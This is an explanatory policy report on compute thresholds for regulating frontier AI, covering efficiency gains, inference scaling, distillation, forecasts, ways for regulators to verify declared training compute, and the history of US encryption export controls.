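Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of 10^26, and they tested only public methods and only pre-training. Their low figure may partly reflect the small scale, because many improvements help large runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a mixture-of-experts design might improve efficiency by only 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but fourfold in a run of 10^25.

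This matters for the extrapolation, which applies a rate estimated largely from big models to a run of less than 10^24 operations, where some of the gains would probably be smaller. The calculation also assumes that progress stayed steady for three years and that the developer knows the best methods, many of which companies keep secret. Nobody had trained a model with 10^26 operations in October 2023, so the calculation's starting point is hypothetical. For these reasons, 4.6 × 10^23 is probably too low. But even at the slowest rate in the table, the compute needed to match a model trained at the American threshold falls to just above the European threshold in three years.

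### Reinforcement learning

The scaling laws describe only the base model's loss, and reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without improving that loss.

Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's own capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Ho and colleagues found a similar rise on their scale, from 1.81 for the June 2024 version of 3.5 Sonnet to 1.97 for the October version (often called 3.6) and 2.22 for 3.7. That is a gain of 0.41 units in about eight months. The best models in the industry were improving by 0.55 units a year, so Anthropic kept up with the frontier while its pre-training loss hardly changed. Part of the gain from 3.6 to 3.7 came from inference compute, since the researchers used scores for 3.7 Sonnet with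 a long allowance for reasoning.

The same is true of OpenAI's models. GPT-4.5 had a better pre-training result than the reasoning model o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against 149 for o3. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models, though the timing alone doesn't prove they caused it.

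A developer can't avoid the European or Californian threshold by moving work into reinforcement learning, because both include it. But operations spent on pretraining and on reinforcement learning count equally, even though their effects can differ. An extra 10^24 operations of pretraining barely improves a very large base model, while the same amount of well-chosen reinforcement learning could improve the finished model a great deal.

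### Inference compute

A model can also become more capable after the developer has stopped counting. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break compute thresholds altogether. Earlier research had found that ten times more inference compute often helps about as much as three to ten times more pre-training. Ord turns this into a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

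effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), but no existing threshold would cover it. If the multiplier is 0.5 instead of 0.7, the equivalent training compute is 10^26 operations, and if it is 1, the equivalent is 10^28.

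Using this much extra compute on every request would be prohibitively expensive, but anyone who can rent a few chips could afford it for a few important ones. If a model with 100 billion active weights normally writes a thousand tokens to answer a question, ten thousand times as much is ten million tokens. At two operations per weight for each token, that takes 2 × 10^18 operations, or about an hour and a half on a single H100 at 40% of its peak speed. It would take longer in practice, because chips usually run less efficiently when they generate text.

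Ord's main reservation is that many methods plateau, after which more inference compute brings no further benefit. A GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But developers were raising the plateau quickly, and OpenAI had shown o3 using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. The benefit is greatest for tasks where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Finding and exploiting a software flaw is such a task, so inference compute may especially improve one of the capabilities that worry governments most.

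Ord was writing when pre-training seemed to have stalled, and he considered a future in which nearly all growth went into inference. That hasn't happened. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But the argument against thresholds still holds, because it only requires that longer reasoning can make some models below a threshold as capable as models above it.

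If a law also counted inference compute, whether a model was regulated might depend on which customer was using it, and the developer could not know the total before release. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models whose post-training prepares them to benefit from long reasoning. The leading developers now all train models this way, so that would come close to lowering the threshold to 10^24 for everyone.

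### Distillation

In distillation, a student model may get much of its ability from the compute used to train its teacher, but the Commission's counting rules exclude that compute. Many developers forbid rivals to distil their models, but if a rival does so anyway, the count still excludes the teacher's training.

Someone has to train the teacher model before other models can learn from it, so a compute threshold can still catch the first model with a new ability if that model required a large training run. The threshold is much worse at finding later models with the same ability. Regulators who examined the teacher would know that the ability existed, but could not tell from compute figures who else had acquired it.

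Distillation can also train the benefits of extra inference into a model. A developer lets a model reason at length, trains a new model to reach the same answers quickly, and repeats the process with the new model. Ord points out that AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. It searched thousands of positions to choose each move, then trained itself to pick such moves without the search. If a language model improved like this, another company could distil the final model without repeating the earlier rounds.

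### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan gave the best evidence so far that a compute threshold can miss frontier models. Radar Digital reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train. According to a LessWrong post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), many took "considerably less", and the figure includes reinforcement learning.

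According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model estimated to have used more than 10^26 operations in training was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. A threshold of 10^26 includes Grok-3 but excludes some of the newer models that had long overtaken it in capability by the end of 2026.

This is a problem for the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which all use that figure. Anthropic itself is probably still covered, because Kaplan's "most" allows for a model above 10^26, and one such model is enough to make a company with Anthropic's revenue a large frontier developer. But California's requirement to publish facts about each new frontier model would not apply to Anthropic's models below the threshold. A rival whose equally capable models were all below 10^26 would have no duties under these laws.

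The disclosure's implications are less clear for the EU's threshold of 10^25, and for the same figure in Anthropic's draft federal bill. A model "under 10^26" might have taken 9 × 10^25 operations, which is above that threshold, or 9 × 10^24, which is below it. Anthropic has not said which models it meant or how far below 10^26 they were. Its count may also omit compute that the Commission would include, such as the compute used to generate synthetic data. If Anthropic distilled any of these models from a larger one, the figure may leave out much of the compute that went into producing them.

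Outsiders can't easily estimate the missing compute figures. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training runs, had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models started with about 3 × 10^26 operations, but considered about a quarter of that in a reply to backslashN. Nesov also suspects that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26. If so, the largest runs still produce the best models, but the threshold misses the models just below them.

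### A fixed threshold also catches more models

While efficient models slip under a fixed threshold, growing budgets push others over it. Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how many.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start with the total compute available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as between 2017 and 2023. Epoch AI starts with the largest training run, which it expects to grow 4.6-fold a year, and estimates how many models will come close to it. It gives a median forecast, a conservative scenario in which investment levels off, and an aggressive one in which investment booms and spreads to more developers.

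| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | End of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | End of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2027 | About 30 | About 10–80 |
| Epoch AI | 10^26 | Start of 2030 | 235 | 61–528 |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, while Epoch AI's run from its conservative scenario to its aggressive one. In both forecasts, the number of new models above the threshold rises each year.

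A law could cover fewer models than these forecasts count, because some will never go on sale in Europe or the United States. It could also cover more, because both forecasts rely on a database of "notable" models, which leaves out many lesser ones, and Epoch AI counts a model and its later post-trained versions as one. Both forecasts also predate Kaplan's disclosure. If other companies have become as efficient as Anthropic, fewer models may cross 10^26 than forecast. The threshold would then be easier to administer but would miss more of the models it was meant to find.

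A hundred extra models would be a serious problem for an authority that has to evaluate them, though only a minor nuisance under a law that mostly requires companies to publish documents. If all 165 models in the median forecast for the 10^25 FLOP threshold were on the European market, the AI Office's evaluation unit, at its July 2026 size, would have more than four models per staff member.

### Hooker's critique

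Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's non-profit lab, made the best-known case against these rules in the 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so the thresholds governments had written would probably fail to reduce risk. The American threshold was higher than the compute used to train any model then in use, so it depended on a prediction about what larger models could do. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

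Hooker's evidence included small models that outperformed much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for example, has 8 billion weights and did better than Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion and came out only seven months earlier. Llama 3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so the parameter method gives about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. Falcon therefore had 22 times as many weights but used only about five times as much compute, though it was still the weaker model.

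Heim and Koessler respond that such mistakes are acceptable in a first filter because capability tests can correct them. Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown had argued in 2023 that better algorithms also help the biggest developers. A small company can do this year what a large one did last year, but the large one has advanced by then, so the biggest training runs should still reach new abilities first.

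That is a good answer to the Falcon example, since Falcon was never the best model of its day. It works less well for the 2026 Claude models, which advanced the frontier with less compute than a 2025 model used. Another weakness is that later tests can clear a harmless model that the filter selects, but nobody is obliged to test a dangerous model that it misses.

By 2025 the two sides were closer than their conclusions suggest. Hooker wanted thresholds that change as models do, combined with other measures of risk. Erben and colleagues also wanted regular reviews, with designation as a backstop. The two sides still disagree about whether compute should come first. Erben and colleagues put compute first mainly because no other measure is available before training, and Hooker's critique doesn't include one.

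### Moving the threshold

To keep a threshold at the same level of capability, a government would have to lower it as algorithms improve. At the sixfold rate, the American threshold would by now have fallen below 10^24 and would cover many ordinary models. By May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably passed 10^23.

The alternative is to keep the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run, one of the options Erben and colleagues gave the Commission. Kumar and Manning forecast that such a threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35, so a regulator could plan its staffing years ahead.

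But a threshold tied to the largest run would miss efficient models too. EconoTimes estimates that today's leading models use about 10^27 operations. A threshold at a tenth of that would be 10^26, and most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below it. The next big run would raise the threshold and exempt more models. Companies also rarely disclose the size of their largest runs, so a regulator would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce the threshold. Otherwise a developer planning a run could not know whether a competitor's run was about to change it.

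### Measuring capability or loss

A government could instead measure what models can do, as the EU may do when it designates a model below its compute threshold. A general test might use a scale like Ho and colleagues'. In late 2025 the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other on that scale, so a rule covering every model within 0.2 units of the best would have selected around ten, whatever their compute.

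A single score hides specialisation, though. Claude models did better on a coding test than the formula predicted and worse on one that used images. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would need a test of hacking, which it could run only once the model existed, and would have to decide how much inference compute to allow during the test.

Pre-training loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, avoids that wait because developers can forecast it before a run and track it throughout. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's own figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, along with the proposal for common limits. Under the proposal, developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

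Loss reflects improvements in algorithms and data, which a count of operations doesn't capture, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning or inference compute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss on OpenAI's chart, although they were released almost three years apart. A limit on loss set just beyond GPT-4's level would therefore have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan also warns that limiting only pre-training could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

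Companies' loss figures aren't comparable yet, either. Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token, as Davidmanheim points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). Anthropic's models would therefore appear closer to a shared limit than they were. Measuring loss per character would solve this, but the companies would still need to test their models on the same text, and OpenAI used text from its own codebase. That text would also have to stay secret, or developers could train on it.

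Anthropic would rather combine several measures: what finished models can do, how well they evade monitoring, and how much AI contributes to building its successors. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies. This approach would cover far more than loss or compute, but it needs skilled people and close access, and much of the work can start only after training.

### Regulating the developer

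The Carnegie Endowment paper proposes regulating companies by their AI spending, which handles efficient models better than a training-compute threshold does. Kumar and Manning assume that 60% to 70% of AI compute goes to work other than training released models, including experiments and inference. A company can therefore have a huge research budget but modest final training runs. Anthropic appears to be such a company, and a spending test would cover it however efficient its models became. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even though it has become a worse guide to individual models.

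Regulators can use spending to find the companies likely to reach a new ability first. It is a poor way to find those that copy the ability, because a small firm that distils a leading model, or adds reasoning to an open-weight one, may spend almost nothing. A regulator would have to test such a firm's model to learn whether it is dangerous.

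## Can a regulator check a reported figure or find an unreported training run?

Because developers report their own compute figures, a regulator may need to check whether a declared figure is right, or to find a training run that nobody declared. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) borrows two terms from arms control for these tasks. "Correctness" means that known chips are doing what their operator declared, and "completeness" means that no chips are missing from the account. Completeness is harder to verify because the regulator may not know whom to ask.

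Erben and colleagues reviewed the available methods in their study for the Joint Research Centre. Private companies hold most of the evidence, so a method is useful only if the law entitles the regulator to see their records. The position in the EU is roughly this:

| Method | Who holds the evidence | Legal power in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing compute estimates | The developer | Articles 53 and 91 of the AI Act |
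| Energy records | The developer, the data centre and the electricity company | Articles 53 and 91 for the developer's figures; probably new law for meter readings |
| Cloud billing records | The cloud company; the developer has its own invoices | Article 91 for the invoices; new law or foreign cooperation for the rest |
| Know-your-customer checks | The cloud company | New law |
| A register of large clusters | Cluster owners and chip sellers | New law, except for public information |
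| Inference from performance | Anyone who can test the model | None needed for a released model; Article 92 for access to others |
| Reports from whistleblowers | Employees | Article 87 protects them |

### Checking a declared figure

The easiest check is to compare several estimates of the compute used in the same training run. The AI Act requires developers to document a model's training compute, training time, design and known or estimated energy use, and the Commission can ask for these documents even when a model is below the threshold. It could then check whether the hardware and parameter formulas give similar results.

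Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between estimates as evidence of a breach. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so the regulator has to allow some room. But a tenfold gap is a loose test for a legal threshold, since a model could be several times over 10^25 without producing one. A fourfold or fivefold gap would at least justify asking for the numbers behind each estimate.

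The estimates can match and still be wrong, because the developer supplies the inputs to both formulas. If all the inputs are too low by the same proportion, comparing the estimates won't reveal the error. Erben and colleagues accept that comparison cannot detect a consistent false account. To detect one, the authority or someone it trusts would need access to the machines. Comparison does make lying harder, because a false figure must also fit the training dates, the size of the cluster and the energy use.

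An inspector with access to the machines could do more. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes re-running part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust, to confirm that it took place. It also describes "compute accounting", in which an operator shows that its other work used so many of its chip-hours that too few were left for a large training run.

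A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s has 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days. A training run of 10^25 operations takes about 7 million chip-hours at 40% of the chip's 16-bit peak speed, so the operator would have to account for more than two thirds of the site's time to rule out such a run. The site is too small to complete a run of 10^26 operations in that period, so the operator wouldn't have to account for any of its time to rule one out.

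### Electricity as a check

A regulator could get another estimate to compare by working backwards from electricity use to chip-hours and then to operations. Parshall estimates that an H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt, and adds 60% for cooling at a small site. At that rate, seven million chip-hours would take about 11 million kilowatt-hours, roughly what a thousand American homes use in a year.

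An estimate of a training run's computation based on electricity use would be rough. The regulator would need to know which chips did the work, because Nvidia's newer liquid-cooled servers need about half as much power as the H100 for the same computing speed. It would also need electricity figures for the run alone, because a site's total may include answering customers' questions, which can use a great deal of electricity.

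A power meter that takes readings more often might show whether a site is training a model at all. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham published one that October in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). During training, the chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm that serving customers does not produce. The researchers adapted a method from sonar to follow the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down.

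In simulations where the operator hid nothing, the method recognised at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms 1% of the time. The researchers then tried eight ways of hiding the signal. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale experiments, an operator using it also needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

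These results are promising, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre, and other equipment with a similar cycle can set off the detector. The meter must also take at least two readings a second. Most American commercial meters record only every 15 minutes or hour, so a regulator would need the right to install its own. Even then, the method can detect that training is happening but can't measure how many operations it has used.

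### Cloud companies as intermediaries

A cloud company's billing and performance records show which chips a customer used, for how long, and how they were connected. A customer's use of tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks suggests a large training run.

The regulator can use the same records to estimate an upper limit on the run's size by multiplying the chips' combined peak speed by the rental time and an assumed rate of use. A customer that rented 20,000 H100s for 60 days could have performed about 4 × 10^25 operations at 40% of peak. If it reported using 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model, the regulator could ask how it used the remaining capacity. The explanation may be innocent, such as running experiments or serving its own users.

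Software can help distinguish training from other work. According to Ansari, classifiers that used signals such as power and network traffic recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work.

Cloud records are most useful when the cloud company is independent of the developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google and Meta mostly own theirs and xAI mostly uses its own data centres. For Google's models, the regulator would be checking Google's figure against Google's own records. Even for Anthropic, two of the main suppliers, Amazon and Google, are also investors in the company.

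### Most of the machines are outside Europe

Erben and colleagues consider cloud checks technically feasible but legally difficult, because around 75% of data centres are outside Europe. The proportion outside Europe is probably higher for AI computing. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their dataset and China 15%, which leaves at most 10% for Europe and everyone else. Their dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though they think the shares are broadly representative.

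The Commission would need either cooperation from foreign governments, such as the US government, or a way to apply EU law to cloud companies abroad. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary arrangement in which a developer asks its cloud company for records and submits them as proof of compliance, though the cloud company would have no duty to supply them.

The Commission can request some of the evidence more directly, from the developer itself, under Article 91. A developer that sells its model in Europe has to answer these requests wherever its machines are, and they could presumably cover its cloud invoices. The Commission would still rely on the developer's copies, but it could fine the developer for false ones. These requests would not help the Commission find a company it doesn't know about.

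### Finding large customers

To find an unreported training run, a regulator can start with the companies able to carry one out. Know-your-customer rules for cloud companies would help to identify them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) was an early proposal for such rules. Under this proposal, a cloud company would track each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approached a threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The company could also record who ultimately owned the customer and what the compute was for.

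Banks already do similar checks to prevent money laundering. The Commerce Department proposed a version for AI in 2024 but never finalized it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes limiting such duties to the compute used for frontier AI, so that they affect only a small number of developers and cloud companies.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a stronger arrangement, in which a developer would notify its government before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would confirm the notice before giving the developer access to the chips. A developer could not then rent chips for an undeclared run. However, the cloud company would have to refuse paying customers, and nobody would make this check on a company that owned its chips. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies could keep the same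 records for their own machines. That would reduce the gap, but the regulator would again rely on self-reporting.

### Registers of large clusters

A register of computing clusters would cover machines whether or not their owners rent them out. The 2023 executive order briefly required large US clusters to be registered, but Heim, Fist and colleagues point out that its threshold was so high that it excluded some clusters that could train a frontier model. Regulators can also use company announcements, such as Meta's plan to acquire 350,000 H100s, and could require chip sellers to report large sales.

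A regulator that watched only the best-known laboratories would probably miss most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operational total at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative because outsiders don't know exactly how Google and Meta divide their chips or how many of the chips sold were already running.

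If about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, at least 8 million were probably doing something else, such as ranking posts on social media or running smaller companies' models. About 3,300 H100s, or 0.04% of those 8 million, could perform 10^25 operations, the European threshold, in 90 days. Almost none of this capacity is suspicious, but a regulator that ignored it could easily miss a run above the threshold.

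A register also has to record who uses each cluster, because the user may not be the owner. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. A regulator relying on a list of owners would attribute that computing power to xAI instead of Anthropic.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to show how incomplete public knowledge of AI chips is. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the company that owned them. They attributed about 1.1 million of the other 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. They had traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings, although that search focused on the largest sites and a government could search much more thoroughly.

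Satellites can help find data centres, mainly because their cooling equipment is conspicuous. Detection is reliable above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size would need about ten months to perform 10^26 operations but only one month to perform 10^25, the European threshold. A site a quarter as large could cross the European threshold in four months, and a satellite might not distinguish it from an ordinary building.

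Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden capacity to fail before other forms of control do, because smaller sites will be able to train dangerous models as algorithms improve. Smaller sites are harder to find because they employ fewer people, leave behind fewer permits and news reports, and are similar in size to far more ordinary buildings.

### Searching the electricity grid

A regulator might use electricity records to find sites that satellites miss. Parshall looked for clusters of only 16 H100s, the largest that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would leave unregistered. Such a cluster would take about 50 years to reach 10^25 operations by itself, but small clusters matter because a developer can spread a training run across several sites or providers.

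Sixteen H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, around 20 times as much as the average American home, so they are unlikely to be in a house. About 943,000 of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but few of those use power as steadily as a training cluster does. In one sample of buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% did, few enough that an inspector could reasonably visit them.

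Electricity companies have done this sort of search before. Sacramento's municipal utility identified customers who used more than 3.8 kilowatts on average and gave lists to the police. In British Columbia, the power company compared readings at different points on the grid to find cannabis growers stealing electricity, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that the growers' sites used about as much power as a 16-chip cluster.

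The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a utility looking for stolen power can see that its readings don't add up. A company that pays its bill creates no such discrepancy, and a steady load may come from other equipment that runs all night. Parshall expects that electricity data alone would not settle what some sites are doing. In many scenarios, regulators would need about as many inspections as the roughly 30,000 that American workplace-safety officials carry out each year.

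The government would also need legal access to the meter data. American courts give businesses less protection from searches than they give homes, and officials can obtain administrative warrants for some inspections. Searching millions of customers' records to find one undeclared training run would still raise privacy objections.

### Working backwards from a model's performance

Scaling laws predict a model's performance from its training compute. Erben and colleagues suggest using them in reverse. A regulator would test a model, estimate the loss that matches its scores, and then estimate the compute that would normally produce that loss. The regulator would need no confidential documents and could discover an undeclared model as soon as someone released it.

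Reaching the same performance takes less compute each year, so a surprisingly good score could come from an unreported training run or from a better method. Such a score is therefore a good reason to question a developer, but weak evidence that the developer reported a false figure.

The EU may not need such proof, since the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. The American state laws don't allow this, so a strong test result alone would not bring a model under them. In either place, outsiders cannot test a model that a company keeps secret and uses internally.

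### Reports from employees

An employee may know things that no meter or invoice would show, such as why a company left a job out of its report, and can help a regulator find false figures as well as undeclared runs. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. Erben and colleagues propose secure channels through which staff at cloud companies and developers could report anonymously. They don't settle whether the existing protection is enough.

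A regulator can't count on a whistleblower coming forward, though. The method fails if the people involved approve of the secrecy, are afraid to speak or don't know the total. European law may also offer little protection to an engineer who works in California for an American employer. But even a small chance that someone will expose a false figure makes it riskier to ask several people to help produce one.

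### Audited disclosures of how companies use compute

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, proposed that AI companies publish regular, audited accounts of how they use their compute. The group wants companies to slow AI development by moving chips from research on more capable models to other work, such as serving customers. A company that promises this needs a way to prove it has kept its promise. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, thinks nearly every plan for a slowdown would need these audits, including plans that restrict something other than compute.

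*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a system in which a company would log every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, it would also log the code and datasets. For jobs that run a finished model, it would also log the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output was later used for training. It would keep a transcript of these jobs unless it had agreed with the customer not to.

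People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into work that makes models more capable and work that doesn't. The company would convert its chip-hours into a common unit, estimate how many chips stood idle and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks. The report would include an estimated error rate and describe about 30 projects chosen at random from the work classified as not making models more capable.

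A third-party auditor would verify the report, ideally with government support. Lifland says the auditor would have to confirm that the visible chips did what the company claimed and that the company was using no others. These are again the problems of correctness and completeness, and an auditor would still have to rule out hidden chips.

Dean and Larsen consider the basic version of their proposal too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even with those incentives. In their summary of the proposal (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they say they are not very confident in any particular detail, having published quickly because they considered the matter urgent.

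With an error of 6%, a regulator could tell whether a company had cut its research from 60% of its compute to 20%, but could be much less confident that the company had stayed under a compute threshold. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 6% of that is about 100,000. If the error applies to a company's total compute, that unexplained 6% could perform 10^26 operations in about a month.

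The logs would still help a regulator who already had a particular model in mind, because they would connect chip-hours to code, dates and people. That is better evidence than a single total from the developer. But for research jobs, the proposed log has no entry for the model, so an auditor would have to use the code and the links between jobs to work out which jobs belonged to the same training run.

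Dean and Larsen want companies to make the disclosures first in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later in financial reports, where a false statement could bring heavier liability. No government had required such audits by early December 2026.

### Known companies and rival states

Within one country, or a market such as the EU, the regulator usually knows most of the companies that could train a frontier model. These companies have offices, customers and bank accounts that a court can reach.

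The checks don't have to be perfect to work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on LessWrong, uses a condition from cryptography for when an opponent who wants to stay hidden will give up cheating:

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain

A company with a turnover of €10 billion and a 10% chance of being caught would face an expected fine of up to €30 million under the AI Act, which caps fines at 3% of turnover. In California, where the cap is $1 million per violation, the expected fine for one violation would be at most $100,000. That alone would hardly deter a company of that size. Lost customers, a damaged reputation or an order to withdraw the model could matter more. A domestic regulator can also increase the penalty without improving its detection methods.

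Training runs are harder to deter and detect when a government is hiding them from a rival state. The government might expect a military advantage from the run, and no ordinary fine would outweigh that. It may also control the electricity company, the data centres and the courts, where a domestic regulator would go for evidence. An employee who told a foreign inspector about the run could face prison for espionage.

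Governments would therefore need evidence that does not depend on the other side's goodwill. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute independently and that the government support building a fully verifiable data centre. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down, with inspectors and satellites to confirm that they stayed off. Better verification would let the data centres run again for permitted work.

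## What happened when governments and companies tried to control software directly?

A regulator that can't find a training run could try to control the finished model instead, but anyone with the file of model weights can copy it and send it abroad. The United States had the same problem in the 1990s, when it tried to stop encryption software from leaving the country.

### Encryption export controls

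Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until late 1996, the State Department classed most strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a licence, as exporting weapons did. Officials feared that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use it to keep American intelligence agencies from reading their messages.

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption. Users soon posted it online, and copies reached other countries within days. In 1993 the US government began a criminal investigation into whether its spread abroad counted as exporting a munition without a licence. Prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann or explaining why. Even a conviction would not have stopped the copies already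 abroad from working.

The rules also let people export printed source code freely but required a licence for the same code on a floppy disk, as the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court explained in a later challenge, *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999). In 1997, PGP's supporters used this exemption to ship the program's code to Europe as books, which volunteers there scanned to rebuild the software. The government had reserved the right to restrict printed code that was easy to scan, so authors were unsure whether their books were exempt.

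The controls worked better on companies. From 1992 the government readily approved exports of software with keys of up to 40 bits, so Netscape sold a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, or about 1.1 trillion, and an attacker can try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez did so in eight days, mostly with about 120 ordinary workstations. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values, so the same machines would have needed about 1,400 years. But in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

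Like 10^26 operations, 40 bits was a fixed number in a field where computing kept getting cheaper. As attackers' computers improved, the products that companies could legally export became too weak to be worth buying. American companies complained that they were losing customers to foreign competitors, and the government gave way in stages:

| Date | What companies could generally export |
|---|---|
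| 1992 | Keys of up to 40 bits |
| End of 1996 | 56-bit keys, if the company promised to develop a way for the authorities to recover keys |
| End of 1998 | 56-bit keys without that promise, and stronger ones for banks and some other industries |
| January 2000 | Retail products with keys of any length, after a single technical review |

The January 2000 rules also let people publish encryption source code without a licence, as long as they notified the government. By then the administration's plan for the Clipper chip, which had built-in government access, had failed too.

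The weak keys caused security problems long after the rules ended. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted export-grade encryption, and that attackers could trick some browsers into using it.

### Bernstein and code as speech

The government also risked losing in court. In June 1992, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the doctoral student Daniel Bernstein submitted an encryption program called Snuffle to the State Department and asked whether he needed a licence to publish it. Its source code took up fewer than four printed pages. The department said he did need one, even for the academic paper describing the method. It withdrew the claim about the paper three years later, after Bernstein had sued.

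Bernstein wrote Snuffle partly to protest the rules, which covered encryption but not one-way hash functions. These functions turn an input into a short output that is very hard to reverse. Bernstein thought the distinction was absurd and wanted to show how easily a programmer could build encryption out of a hash function. The code he submitted left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

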